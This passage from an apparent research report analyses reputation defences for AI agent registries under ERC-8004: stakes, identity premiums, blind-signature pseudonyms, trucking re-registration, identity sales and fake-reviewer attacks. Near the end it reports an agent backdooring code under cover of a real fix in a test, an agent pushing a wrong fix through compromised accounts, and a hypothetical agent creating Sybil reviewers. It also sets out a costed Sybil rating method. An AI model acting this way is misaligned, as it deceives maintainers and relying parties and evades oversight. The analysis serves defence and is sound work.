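Gatta and colleagues call this a myopic threshold, because it leaves out everything the principal earns later. An honest agent keeps its customers and goes on earning f in every period. An agent that cheats returns with business of only v₀, which they set at 0.01. In the limiting case, adding these future earnings to both sides changes the requirement to

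s ≥ θ − c − f(1 − βv₀)/(1 − β)

where β is the discount factor. The required stake falls quickly as future income counts for more:

| Discount factor β | Stake needed at maximum business |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 5.5% |
| 0.95 | none |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the myopic figure is more than ten times too high. But 5.5% is probably too low for a real market, because it comes from the limiting case, in which a cheat never rebuilds its reputation. A principal who can restore a good record within a few weeks loses less by cheating, so the registry would need a larger stake to deter them.

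The registry also has to detect the theft and prove it. If only half of all thefts led to forfeiture, the stake would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. The stake must also cover all the jobs an agent has open at once, because a stake sized for one job does little to protect a thousand customers who have all paid in advance.

Locking up money usually means losing income from other uses. Suppose that loss is 0.05 per period for each unit of stake. A 59% stake would then cost an honest agent 0.0295 per period, almost half of its fee income. The cost also makes honesty less profitable compared with cheating, which raises the stake needed at a discount factor of 0.9 from 5.5% to about 11%. Gatta and colleagues show that an honest agent never puts more effort into quality when the required stake rises, and may put in less, because a costlier stake makes additional business less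 profitable. If the stake cost more than the fee, honest work would lose money, and a higher stake could then make cheating more common. They suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

Stakes also require a judge to decide who misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to deposits because fees need no judge and many internet users distrust a central authority with that power. A biased or careless judge can take an honest principal's money, and a false accuser may be able to cause the same loss. ERC-8004 provides neither stakes nor judges.

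### Paying more to agents that stay

Vu and colleagues propose rewarding long-lived identities instead of charging new ones. A provider's price would rise with the number of sales it has completed under its current identity, an increase they call an identity premium.

A customer first checks each provider's most recent rating. A statistical test judges whether the rating is reliable, with an error rate of at most ε, and the customer excludes a provider that seems to have cheated in its last sale. Once k customers have published such a finding, everyone excludes the provider. The remaining providers bid anonymously, and the lowest bid u sets the base price. The winner then receives

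price = u(1 − φ) + f(L)

where φ is a discount imposed on newcomers, L is the number of sales completed and f(L) is the premium, which starts at zero.

The premium has to grow fast enough to make cheating unprofitable. Let γ be the gain from cheating as a share of the price. Cheating raises the chance of exclusion by at least (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ, so Vu and colleagues define

λ = γ / ((1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)

If new identities are free, Vu and colleagues set the premium on the next sale at λ times the price of the current one. A provider that cheats on the current sale gains γ times its price, but risks having to make the next sale at the newcomer's price, without the premium. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain, even if the provider has only one more sale to make. Vu and colleagues prove that honesty is therefore the best choice in every sale except the last, when there is no later premium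 to lose.

If the normal price is 1 and a newcomer's discount is λ, the price after L sales is 1 − λ^(L+1), which approaches the normal price but never exceeds it. If cheating gains a quarter of the price, the test errs a quarter of the time and three findings are enough for exclusion, λ is about 0.62. The provider then receives 38% of the normal price for its first sale, 62% for its second and 99% for its tenth. Over a long career, it loses a total of about one and a half times the price of a single service, which costs an honest newcomer far less than most of the alternatives.

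The scheme fails when cheating is so profitable that λ reaches 1 or more, because the premium must then grow without limit. Vu and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller who takes payment and sends nothing. The seller gains the whole price, which pushes λ above 1 for any test that makes errors. They conclude that an open market of this kind would be practical only if sellers offered a few articles at limited prices. Among AI agents, the premium would suit services where cheating saves only a little computing cost. It would be a poor fit for agents that hold their customers' funds.

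It is also uncertain whether customers would pay established providers more. Vu and colleagues cite research that found eBay buyers paid reputable sellers about 8% more, which suggests that a premium can arise without enforcement. But each customer would save money by choosing a new provider at the discounted price and leaving others to pay the premium. Vu and colleagues suggest sending established providers more customers instead of raising their prices.

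The hardest assumption to meet is that a test for false ratings is right more often than not, whatever the attackers do. With the error rate and threshold from the example, an honest provider can expect at least 64 sales before it is wrongly excluded, even if others constantly smear it. But that figure depends on the error bound, and nobody has shown that a test can meet the bound in a registry where most reviewers appear to be Sybils. Sales counts can also be manipulated, because a principal who buys from its own agent can increase L for little more than the transaction fees.

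### One pseudonym per person

A community could avoid charging newcomers if each person could have only one identifier. Requiring real names could enforce this, but Friedman and Resnick point out that an online support group for people with AIDS couldn't work that way. They propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, an untraceable pseudonym that its holder cannot replace.

The scheme depends on an intermediary that knows applicants' real identities but must not learn their pseudonyms. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has never applied before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The applicant takes out the letter and has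 a signed pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen.

The electronic version is called a blind signature. Everyone begins with a cryptographic key tied to their real identity, and the procedure has five steps:

1. The applicant creates a new pair of keys. The public key, treated as a number m, will be her pseudonym.
2. She hides m by multiplying it by a random factor and sends the result to the intermediary, signing the request with her real key.
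3. The intermediary checks its list. If she has never received a pseudonym for this community, it signs the hidden number and records that she has now had her one certificate.
4. She removes the random factor, which leaves the intermediary's valid signature on m itself.
5. She shows this certificate to other members and signs her messages with the pseudonym's private key.

The fourth step works because of a property of the mathematics. In RSA, a widely used signature system, the intermediary publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after division by n, gives back the original number. The applicant picks a random r and sends m × rᵉ. The intermediary raises this to the power d, which gives

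(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (remainder after division by n)

The applicant divides by r to get mᵈ, the signature on her pseudonym. For example, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and let the pseudonym m be 4 and the random factor r be 2. She sends 4 × 2³ = 32. The intermediary computes 32⁷, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 33. She divides this remainder by 2 to get the signature, 16. Anyone can check it by computing 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, the pseudonym, when divided by 33. The intermediary has seen only 32. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out d from n and e.

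The intermediary can still guess who is behind a pseudonym by watching when it first appears. If one person applied on Monday morning and a new pseudonym started trading that afternoon, the intermediary can easily link the two. Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random length of time before using a new identifier.

Permanent identifiers are optional. In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, however, everyone defects against members with ordinary identifiers, so people choose permanent ones to show that they can't abandon a bad record. Cooperation is then almost complete, and newcomers don't have to put up with defection before others cooperate with them. Unlike the result for entry fees, this result also holds when members differ in wealth.

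A community has to decide how widely one pseudonym should apply. Friedman and Resnick ask whether an eBay user should have one pseudonym for each category, one for the whole site, or one shared with every other auction service. A wider scope makes a cheat's bad record visible in more places, but it also lets strangers connect activities that a person wants to keep apart, such as, in their example, selling sex toys and selling children's toys.

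The intermediary must also be a monopolist, unless its competitors share their lists of who has already applied. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the position under a contract with fixed fees, deadlines and regular audits. The audits matter because a dishonest intermediary could secretly issue extra pseudonyms to its friends.

Personhood credentials are a newer version of the same idea. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold its credential, and the holder can then prove this to a website without giving a name. As AI systems get better at passing for people online, the credential can also show that a human is behind an account.

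For AI agents, the scheme's limit should apply to principals rather than to individual agents, because a person may have good reasons to run twenty of them. All of a principal's agents would show the same pseudonym. A relying party could then see that agent 90,000 belongs to the principal who abandoned agent 500, without learning who that is. But it wouldn't know whom to sue, since even the intermediary couldn't connect the pseudonym to a name.

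### What happened with trucking companies

The best field evidence on re-registration comes from American trucking. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) registers trucking and bus companies that operate across state lines and can order unsafe ones to stop. Some companies ordered to stop, known in the industry as chameleon carriers, register again under a new identity and keep operating.

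Heavy Duty Trucking (2009), a trade magazine, reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had found 20 motor coach companies and 1,073 trucking companies operating again after regulators fined them and ordered them off the road. The companies had changed details such as their names, owners' names, addresses and phone numbers.

The GAO then looked for a way to detect such companies from registration data. In *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), it classified a new applicant as having "chameleon attributes" if its details matched those of an older company that had a motive to disappear, such as a history of safety violations. The number of such applicants rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. Of these applicants, 18% later had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes involving these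 carriers killed 217 people and injured 3,561 between 2005 and 2010.

These figures count matches, not proven chameleons, and some of the matches were probably legitimate successor companies. To establish the true number, the FMCSA would have had to investigate tens of thousands of applicants a year. The difference in crash rates shows that the old company's record helps predict how safely the new one will drive, but not that changing identity makes a company more dangerous. Whitewashing removes that record, and customers who saw only a clean new registration would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about three.

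FMCSA's *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013) gives the formula for the match. Each matching detail adds points:

| Matching detail | Points |
|---|---|
| Company name and officer's name together | 1 |
| Social Security number | 2 |
| Employer identification number | 2 |
| Dun & Bradstreet business number | 2 |
| Phone number | 1 |
| Address | 0.5 |

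The GAO treated a score of 1.5 or more as suspicious. A shared Social Security number was enough by itself, but a shared company name and officer's name were not. The FMCSA then looked for a motive in the older company's record: a bankruptcy, a crash with injuries or deaths, a fine, an order to stop operating, an imminent hazard order or an unsatisfactory safety rating. Its prototype flagged only scores above 1.5, so it would miss a company that kept just its old phone number and address, which would score 1.5 and be flagged under the GAO's rule.

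The FMCSA loaded 3,742 applications from 2013 into the prototype, along with known chameleon cases, and judged it generally successful. It gave no rates of false alarms or missed cases but planned to measure them later. A careful cheat can also lower its score by using a new company, phone number and address, and naming someone else as its officer. The Dun & Bradstreet number was less useful for screening applicants than in the GAO's study, because many new companies don't have one yet.

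Detecting a reincarnated company didn't guarantee that the agency could enforce the rules against it. According to GAO, cases took a lot of legal work, maximum fines were low, and the agency couldn't stop a company from obtaining several registration numbers. Officials also had to gather evidence that met both state and federal legal standards. A federal rule that took effect in May 2012 set a single standard and let the agency merge the records of an old company and its reincarnation. Merging the records attaches the company's bad record to its new identity, which penalizing the old identity alone can't do. Routine vetting covered only bus companies and movers, about 2% of new applicants, until the agency extended it to all carriers in February 2016.

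Checks remained weak for another decade. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) says that applicants had needed only an email address, a name and a physical address. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* reports about 55,000 new registration numbers in the first half of 2025. Meanwhile, the private company DAT had built a free tool for checking whether a carrier's phone number or address had belonged to a carrier that had shut down.

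The replacement system, Motus, opened to supporting companies such as insurers on 8 December 2025, according to the Federal Register (2026), and to carriers on 19 May 2026. Applicants must now show government identification and scan their faces, and outside services check that their businesses exist. CCJ's *FMCSA readies launch of new motor carrier registration system* names two private firms, IDEMIA and CLEAR, as the identity checkers. Dills (2026) reports in *FMCSA's Motus* that existing companies must also pass the check before they can claim their profiles. If only newcomers were checked, cheats could still use old, unverified registrations.

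The size of that stock is unclear. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Unveils Motus to Modernize Carrier Registration* reports that 396,000 (18%) of the 2.2 million letters the agency sent to registered users were undeliverable. Some of the addresses may have been fraudulent, but others probably belonged to businesses that had closed.

Motus has already caused trouble for honest companies. By September, the FMCSA had suspended enforcement of the updates that carriers must file every two years while it worked on problems with the new system, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026). The agency also warned about phishing sites that imitated Motus. Such a site can collect the documents a cheat needs to register as someone else.

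Motus has been open to carriers for little more than six months, which is too short to tell whether it reduces re-registration or crashes. Lawmakers have already proposed a bill that would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registration numbers immediately (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026). Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Catching chameleons*, compares the bill with the SAFE Act, which takes a different approach to detecting repeat offenders.

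### Binding an agent to a verified principal

An agent registry could adopt the same kind of check. An issuer would verify the principal's documents and then sign an attestation that the principal controls the agent's cryptographic key. Relying parties could check the signature themselves. If the principal registered a second agent, that agent's attestation would point to the same principal, and the old record would remain visible.

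Trucking shows that the check has to cover the people behind a company, because they can easily form a new one with a new name and employer number. The GAO's formula gave its highest scores to numbers that identify a person or business, but only a Social Security number stays the same when its holder starts another company.

Matching without verification would work less well for agents than it did for trucks. Software doesn't need an office or a phone line, and thousands of unrelated agents share the same template descriptions. A registry could compare service addresses and payment accounts instead, but a principal can replace both within minutes.

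#### Rented identities

A cheat can get around verification by paying someone else to register. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend an identity that they also use for everything else. They also argued that the check puts almost no burden on honest users but a significant one on anyone who needs several identities. Still, some people will rent out their identities, and a face scan at registration doesn't show who controls the agent a week later.

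If an agent's only cost of starting again is the price of renting an identity, that price is the reset cost in the model of Gatta and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no stake, it must be at least a tenth of the business an established agent handles in one period to deter cheating. A rental price of $50 would therefore deter agents that handle up to about $470 per period. For an agent entrusted with $10,000, the price would have to exceed $1,000. Verification alone can protect small purchases, but larger ones also need a stake or a rule that makes the person who lent the identity liable for the loss.

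#### Privacy and exclusion

If a registry publishes principals' verified names, anyone can see what a person's agents buy, sell and ask for. Pseudonyms prevent this but remove legal accountability. As a compromise, the issuer could keep the name and release it only after a proven fraud. Victims would then have someone to pursue, and honest principals would stay private as long as the issuer was trustworthy and nobody stole its files. Using a different pseudonym in each registry would keep strangers from linking a principal's activities across registries, but it would also let a cheat start again in another registry with a clean record.

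Any identity check will reject some honest people, either because they lack the required documents or because the system makes a mistake. This does the most harm when verification is the only way into the market. Friedman and Resnick's identifiers were nominally optional, but members of their community defected against everyone who didn't have one. A registry can give newcomers a real choice by accepting a stake in place of a verified identity. Principals with documents but little money could then verify their identity, and those with money who want to stay anonymous could post a stake. A newcomer with neither documents nor money would have to start with sales so small that the customer can afford to lose the payment.

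## Buying an established identity, or building one to abuse

A principal can avoid the newcomer's disadvantages by using an identity that already has a good record. It can buy the identity from someone who earned the record honestly, or build one itself through small, harmless deals and then commit fraud in a large one. In both cases, every rating may be truthful but still misleading, because it describes either another principal's conduct or conduct in deals with nothing worth stealing.

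### What the buyer of an agent gets

An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so its ratings stay with it when it changes owners. Ethereum's draft standard lists marketplaces for browsing and transferring agents among its uses. Someone who buys only the token gets the ratings without the software or the people that earned them, and can point the registration file to a different service.

The sale also weakens the registry's rule against rating one's own agent, because the registry checks who owns the agent only when it accepts a rating. If a customer buys an agent it has praised, the praise stays in the record, and the former owner can now add more.

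Trademark law has dealt with the same problem. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, explain that American law lets owners sell a trademark only along with the right to produce the goods it identifies. The international TRIPS agreement, which the United States has signed, lets owners sell a trademark with or without the business. ERC-8004 follows the more permissive TRIPS approach.

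### Why good names find buyers

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that carries their reputation. In the model, if customers can't see when a name changes owners, names are always actively traded, and bad firms are always among the buyers of good names. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) extends the model to firms that can choose how hard to work.

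Sellers in the extended model work for two periods and then retire. A share γ of them are good and succeed at a job with probability P. The rest are opportunistic and succeed with probability e × P, where e is their effort, from 0 to 1. Effort lowers their payoff. Customers pay in advance. They can see whether the last job under a name succeeded, but not whether the name has changed owners since. A seller who fails takes a new name for free.

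If names can't be sold, an opportunistic seller about to retire makes no effort, because the customer has already paid and there is no next job. A market for names changes this. If customers pay w(S) to a seller whose name has a success behind it and w(N) to one with a new name, a successful name is worth

v = w(S) − w(N)

to whoever uses it next. A young seller who succeeds keeps the name and earns v more in the next period, and a retiring seller who succeeds sells the name for v. Both therefore raise their effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it adds to P × e × v, their expected reward. Tadelis calls these incentives "ageless". For agents, this is the best argument for allowing sales, because a principal who plans to leave the business has a reason to treat customers well until the end.

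Tadelis shows by contradiction that successful names must be bought and sold. If nobody would pay for a successful name, it would earn its owner no more than a new one. Opportunistic sellers would then have no reason to make an effort, and they would all fail. Only good sellers would have successful names, so customers would pay more to buy from them, and newcomers would want to buy those names, which contradicts the assumption.

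Opportunistic sellers buy good names because customers pay more for work sold under a good name, and pay before they see the work. The name adds the same amount to an honest seller's income from the next job as to an opportunistic seller's, so the honest seller has no reason to bid more for it. Over a longer career, the opportunistic seller may value the name more, since an honest seller can expect to build a good record without buying one. If customers believed that only honest sellers bought good names, they would pay more for work sold under them, which would make the names more attractive to opportunistic sellers.

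Tadelis's formulas show how much such purchases dilute a record. Suppose half of all sellers are good and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are opportunistic and make no effort. A success is worth 1 to the customer, and both types of newcomer are equally likely to buy a name. Without trade, every successful name belongs to a good seller. With trade, only half of these names still belong to the sellers who earned them. The rest belong to buyers, and only half of those buyers are good.

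| | No trade in names | Hidden trade in names |
|---|---|---|
| Share of successful names held by good sellers | 100% | 75% |
| Price customers pay for a successful name's next job | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Price customers pay for a new name's next job | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Reward for a success, v | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Trade in names cuts a young seller's reward for success from 0.50 to 0.33 and raises a retiring seller's from zero to 0.33. In equilibrium, opportunistic sellers may make some effort, which narrows the difference between successful and new names. In Tadelis's comparison, trade reduces the young seller's reward whenever fewer than two thirds of each generation are good sellers who succeed.

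### Do customers benefit from the trade?

Economists disagree about whether a market in names improves what customers receive. Filipovich (2000) examined several economies in which generations of sellers overlap and buyers have imperfect information. Trade in names did not improve outcomes in any of these economies and could make outcomes worse.

Marvel and Ye looked at which sellers enter the market. Sellers in their model have a fixed ability, so the prospect of selling their name can't make them work harder. Customers know that some successful names are bought, so they pay less to sellers who have one, and a successful seller earns less while working. The seller recovers exactly this amount by selling the name at retirement. But money that arrives later is worth less, so everyone except the first generation is worse off and fewer sellers enter.

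A ban on trading identities is therefore useful when entry is expensive and too few good sellers join, but when entry is cheap and low-ability sellers crowd in, allowing trade can help by keeping some of them out. ERC-8004 charges only a transaction fee for registration, which by this reasoning would count against a ban. However, the model doesn't include a principal who registers hundreds of identities to deceive others, and building a capable agent may cost far more than registering it.

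Different buyers may also want different records. In a related model, where customers see only noisy signals of a firm's effort, a competent newcomer is most likely to buy an average reputation and try to improve it. Inept newcomers do better by buying an excellent reputation and running it down, or by buying a poor one. If agent markets work the same way, a relying party should be more suspicious when a top-rated agent is sold than when a mediocre one is.

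The effects of selling a name depend on whether customers can see the sale. Tadelis found that when ownership changes are public, the market for names can collapse, which can reduce total welfare because retiring sellers lose their reason to work. In a later model of business sales, disclosure does no harm. Customers see that the owner has changed but stay in equilibrium, because buyers who won't exploit an established customer base value it more and outbid those who would. Which result fits AI agents depends on whether buyers expect to keep the business they acquire, and nobody has measured that.

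### Many small deals before a large one

Instead of buying an identity, a principal can build a record through deals too small to be worth cheating on. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan documented how cheap this was on eBay, in a study that the University of California, Berkeley summarized in *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007). Between June and December 2005, they found 526 sellers who had posted 6,526 listings for nearly worthless items, apparently just to collect feedback. More than three quarters of the listings sold. Buyers and sellers could rate each other, so each sale could improve two records.

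More than 80% of the listings offered the item at a fixed price of one cent. A seller paid 30 cents in eBay fees on such a sale and so lost 29 cents. That makes sense only if the rating is worth more than the loss. Brown and Morgan also bought a "Positive Feedback Ebook" for a cent from each of three sellers. It was a three-page file that advised buying a hundred almost free items to gain a hundred points within days. In a spring 2006 follow-up, they counted 398 such listings in about five weeks.

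One seller, whom Brown and Morgan called the "landseller", posted 304 of these offers in June 2005 at a net loss of $87.64. Once his feedback score had reached 598, he began to offer undeveloped land in the southern United States, with opening bids between $2,200 and $6,000. A single sale at the lowest opening bid would have brought in 25 times what he had lost on the earlier offers. His earlier feedback had all been positive, but he received no positive feedback for any of the land deals. This is suspicious but doesn't prove fraud, since buyers may not leave a rating.

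The landseller's ratings were little evidence of how he would handle a land sale, because he earned them by completing penny sales, where cheating would have gained him a cent. An AI agent can complete many more such deals than a person, at any hour, and a principal can prepare several agents at once. The decision to cash in the finished record follows the same calculation as in Gatta and colleagues' model.

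### Extensions, packages and maintainers

Software users face a similar problem, because they install updates based on a project's past record. In 2020, the developer of The Great Suspender, a browser extension with about two million users, sold it to an undisclosed buyer. It kept its name and users, and Google removed it from its store in February 2021 because it contained malware. Someone can also gain control of a project without buying it. In 2018, the author of event-stream, a widely used JavaScript package, gave control of it to a volunteer, who then added a component with hidden code for stealing bitcoin.

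The attack on xz Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, relied on a track record built for the purpose. An account named Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021. Other accounts, apparently part of the same effort, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan became a maintainer. In February 2024, the account released a version with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it about a month later while investigating slow remote logins.

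More than two years of skilled work is a lot for most attackers, but AI agents can reduce it. In early 2026, well-known open-source projects were accepting contributions from an AI agent that also advertised paid help with setting up another agent platform. Security researchers called this "reputation farming", although the agent's changes were harmless, passed human review and improved the software. If such an agent were preparing an attack, a maintainer couldn't distinguish it from an honest contributor by its work, because the work would be equally good until the attack. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), an agent in a UK government test used a genuine bug fix as cover for malicious code and a second account to vouch for it.

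An attacker can also steal someone else's track record. In May 2026, volunteers at Fedora, a Linux distribution, noticed that an AI system was acting through an existing contributor's accounts. Williamson (2026) reported on the project's mailing list that the contributor said someone had compromised his credentials. Williamson also began to review the accounts' past actions. According to It's FOSS, the agent submitted an incorrect fix to Fedora's installer and answered a maintainer's objections until the maintainer gave in. The team later reversed the change, but a release had already included two related changes. It is unclear whether anyone intended harm, or how much the account's history influenced the maintainer.

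### Showing who owned the agent when

The simplest control on sales is to show the relying party when an agent changed owners and which ratings predate the change. ERC-8004 needs no new rules for this, because the blockchain publicly records every transfer of a token. Ownership changes therefore need not be hidden as they are in Tadelis's model, at least when the token itself is transferred. But the registry's averaging function doesn't separate ratings by owner, so someone has to build software that does.

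A transfer is weak evidence of a sale. The platform account that Xiong and colleagues traced on Base transferred 99% of its 6,975 identities, and a second platform, Execution Market, transferred 125 of its 194 identities to 40 addresses. Both patterns fit a service that registers agents for its users and then hands them over. A warning on every transferred agent would appear on all of these agents too, and relying parties would soon learn to ignore it.

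The timing of the transfer helps distinguish the two cases. An identity that moves before it has any ratings carries no reputation to its new owner, so a warning is needed only when a rated identity moves. Even then, the owner may just have moved the agent to a more secure account. The blockchain shows that the address changed, but the relying party still has to find out whether the agent has a new principal.

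### Discounting or resetting the record

A registry or relying party can go further and give old ratings less weight after a transfer, but this doesn't change a plain average until the new owner's ratings arrive. An agent with 200 ratings averaging 95 still averages 95 if every rating counts for a tenth as much. New ratings then move the score faster, but the first customers after the sale, who are in the most danger, get no protection.

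The discount works from the first day if the score also includes a fixed amount of doubt. Suppose the relying party starts every agent at a newcomer's score p, and counts this score as if it were k ratings. For an agent with n old ratings that average s, of which a share r of the weight survives the transfer:

score = (r × n × s + k × p) / (r × n + k)

If p is 50 and k is 20, the agent in the example scores about 91 before the sale. Keeping a tenth of the old weight lowers the score to 72.5, and a full reset lowers it to 50.

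Any reduction also lowers the price an honest seller can get for its record. In Tadelis's model, the sale price is the retiring seller's only reward for effort, so a full reset removes that reward and gives a departing principal more reason to cheat its last customers. A reset also penalizes a buyer who takes over the software and staff and runs the service as before.

Splitting the record would do less damage. If the software came with the agent, accuracy ratings could keep most of their weight, while ratings of the principal's honesty would start again. But ERC-8004 lets reviewers choose the tags on their ratings, and a reviewer who enters a single number for "trust" may mean either accuracy or honesty.

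### Forbidding transfers

A registry could also make identities non-transferable, so that a token stays with the address that registered it. This would stop open sales. It would also stop platforms from registering agents on behalf of users, unless they registered each one directly to its user's address. A principal who suspected that someone had copied its key couldn't move the agent to a new address, and would have to start again as a newcomer or continue with an insecure identity.

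A worse problem with banning transfers is that principals could still sell the secret key instead of the token, leaving no public record of the sale. That recreates the conditions of Tadelis's original result, in which hidden trade occurs in every equilibrium. A registry that allows transfers and shows them clearly will probably record more sales than one that forbids them.

### Handovers that leave no trace

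When a principal hands over its key, the token stays at the same address and every signature remains valid. The registry records no transfer, so no reset or warning applies. The seller may keep a copy of the key and take the agent back, which probably lowers the price of such identities, but a buyer who plans a single large fraud needs control for only a few days.

Some owner addresses are programs instead of ordinary accounts. Such a program can replace the keys that control it while its address stays the same, which removes the seller's access without moving the token. Shared contracts can also hide a change of control from relying parties. The project UniAgent, for example, keeps 1,243 agent tokens in one contract. The registry names that contract as the owner, so a change in who runs one of the agents may not appear in the registry.

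Selling a whole company leaves even less to detect. The company still controls the key, and an attestation that names it as the principal is still true. American trademark law accepts such sales on the reasoning that the business that earned the name is sold with it. That is often correct on the day of the sale, but the new owners can replace the staff or cut costs the day after. A registry that verifies principals could require companies to report a change of control, though a dishonest buyer won't file the report. It could also let attestations expire after a year, so that an issuer checks again who is in charge, but a year is long enough to commit fraud.

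More frequent audits of the agent's work can catch some of what these controls miss, even if the auditor doesn't know about the sale. In one economic model of traded online reputations, audits help separate honest users from dishonest ones, and more frequent audits can substitute for a harsher reputation system. But an audit of ordinary jobs would have found nothing wrong with the landseller before he offered land.

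### Limiting what a good record can unlock

A relying party can protect itself without knowing who controls an agent by limiting how much it entrusts to the agent on the strength of its record. The simplest limit is a fixed amount per job, which caps the loss from each job whether the principal bought, stole or built the identity.

Weighting ratings by the value of each deal would have warned the landseller's second victim, but not his first. Suppose all 304 of his offers had sold for a cent each with positive ratings, and a land buyer had then complained about a $2,200 sale. His record would have been 99.7% positive if every rating counted equally, and about 0.1% positive if ratings were weighted by value. Before the complaint, it would have been 100% positive under either rule.

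To protect the first one, the relying party has to look at the total value of past deals as well as the average rating. For instance, it might entrust an agent with no more than the total value of the deals that agent has already completed successfully. The landseller's 304 penny sales would have qualified him for a sale of $3.04. He would have needed at least $2,200 in completed sales to qualify for one of $2,200.

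Even under this rule, an attacker can reach large jobs quickly. An agent that starts with a $1 job can double its total with each further job, so 13 jobs are enough to qualify for one worth $2,200. If the jobs are real, it also earns money along the way. The rule delays the fraud and limits its size, but the principal may still gain more by cheating at the end than by continuing. A stake, or payment held back until the customer accepts the work, can remove that remaining incentive to cheat.

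The limit also has to cover all of an agent's open jobs together. Otherwise an agent that qualifies for $2,200 can accept that amount from fifty customers on the same afternoon and disappear with $110,000. Enforcing a shared limit requires a common record of unfinished jobs, which ERC-8004 doesn't provide, and customers would have to reveal what they paid. Honest newcomers would also have to turn down large jobs they could do well.

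For work such as software maintenance, where contributions have no price, the limit has to be on access instead. A project can let a trusted contributor propose changes but require a second, independent person to approve each release. The xz account could publish releases itself. Approval from a second account would have added nothing if the same people controlled both. Limits based on money fail for the same reason if the agent's customers are other identities of its principal.

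## Fake reviewers in agent registries

A principal can use other identities to pose as its agent's customers and reviewers. In ERC-8004, reviewers don't have to be customers, so the principal pays only transaction fees to post favorable reviews of its own agent.

### How one principal becomes twenty reviewers

Suppose a principal owns an agent on Base with ten ratings averaging 70, and wants customers to see an average of 90. It can get there in four steps:

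1. It creates twenty new addresses, at no cost.
2. It sends each address a tiny amount of the chain's currency, enough to pay a fee.
3. It submits a rating of 100 for the agent from each address.
4. The registry records all twenty ratings, because none of the addresses is the agent's owner or operator.

The principal could also send all twenty ratings from one address, because the registry lets an address rate the same agent repeatedly. Xiong and colleagues found a reviewer on Base that had rated one agent 1,181 times. Ratings from separate addresses look more convincing, and a relying party who counts each reviewer only once would still count all twenty.

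An agent might create fake reviewers without its principal telling it to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that looks for a way to raise its reputation and decides to register many identities. Another agent, vetting it before a deal, sees many endorsements and misses the one real warning among them.

### How many ratings it takes

Let n be the number of ratings an agent already has, m their average, τ the target and max the highest rating allowed. After k more ratings at the maximum, the average is (n × m + k × max) / (n + k). For this to reach τ, k × (max − τ) must be at least n × (τ − m). The smallest number of ratings that will do is therefore

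k = ⌈n(τ − m) / (max − τ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, k is 10 × 20 / 10 = 20. The median fee for submitting a rating on Base was $0.0027, so the twenty ratings cost about five cents, plus the fees for funding the addresses. They would cost about eight cents on BNB Smart Chain and $1.10 on Ethereum.

The number of fake ratings needed grows in proportion to the number of ratings an agent already has. An agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 70 would need 2,000 fake ones to reach 90, which would still cost only $5.40. Targets close to the maximum require more ratings. Lifting the agent with ten ratings to 99 instead of 90 would take 290 fake ratings.

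It takes far fewer fake ratings to damage a high-scoring rival than to raise a score. If the lowest rating is 0, three zeros pull the average of ten ratings from 90 to below 70, whereas lifting the average from 70 to 90 took twenty ratings of 100.

Most agents have so few ratings that even the upward attack takes only a few fake ones. Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to tags that appear to use a scale from 0 to 100. On each chain, the median agent needed a single rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

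ERC-8004 itself has no maximum of 100. It accepts any value up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one rating can produce any realistic average. The value v that moves the average to τ is

v = (n + 1) × τ − n × m

For the agent with ten ratings, this is 11 × 90 − 10 × 70 = 290. A long record offers no protection, because the attacker can submit a more extreme rating. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

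Software that reads the registry can't treat every large value as an attack, even though a score of 290 looks odd among scores out of 100. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 reported revenues. Xiong and colleagues recommend enforcing a range for each tag and replacing the mean with a more robust rule. A range would block the single extreme rating but not the twenty ratings of 100, which all fall within it.

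### Three chains up to May 2026

To measure how common this is, Xiong and colleagues combined their registry data up to 13 May 2026 with the linked files, fees and related x402 payments. They flagged reviewers as Sybils if their addresses were first funded from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
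| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
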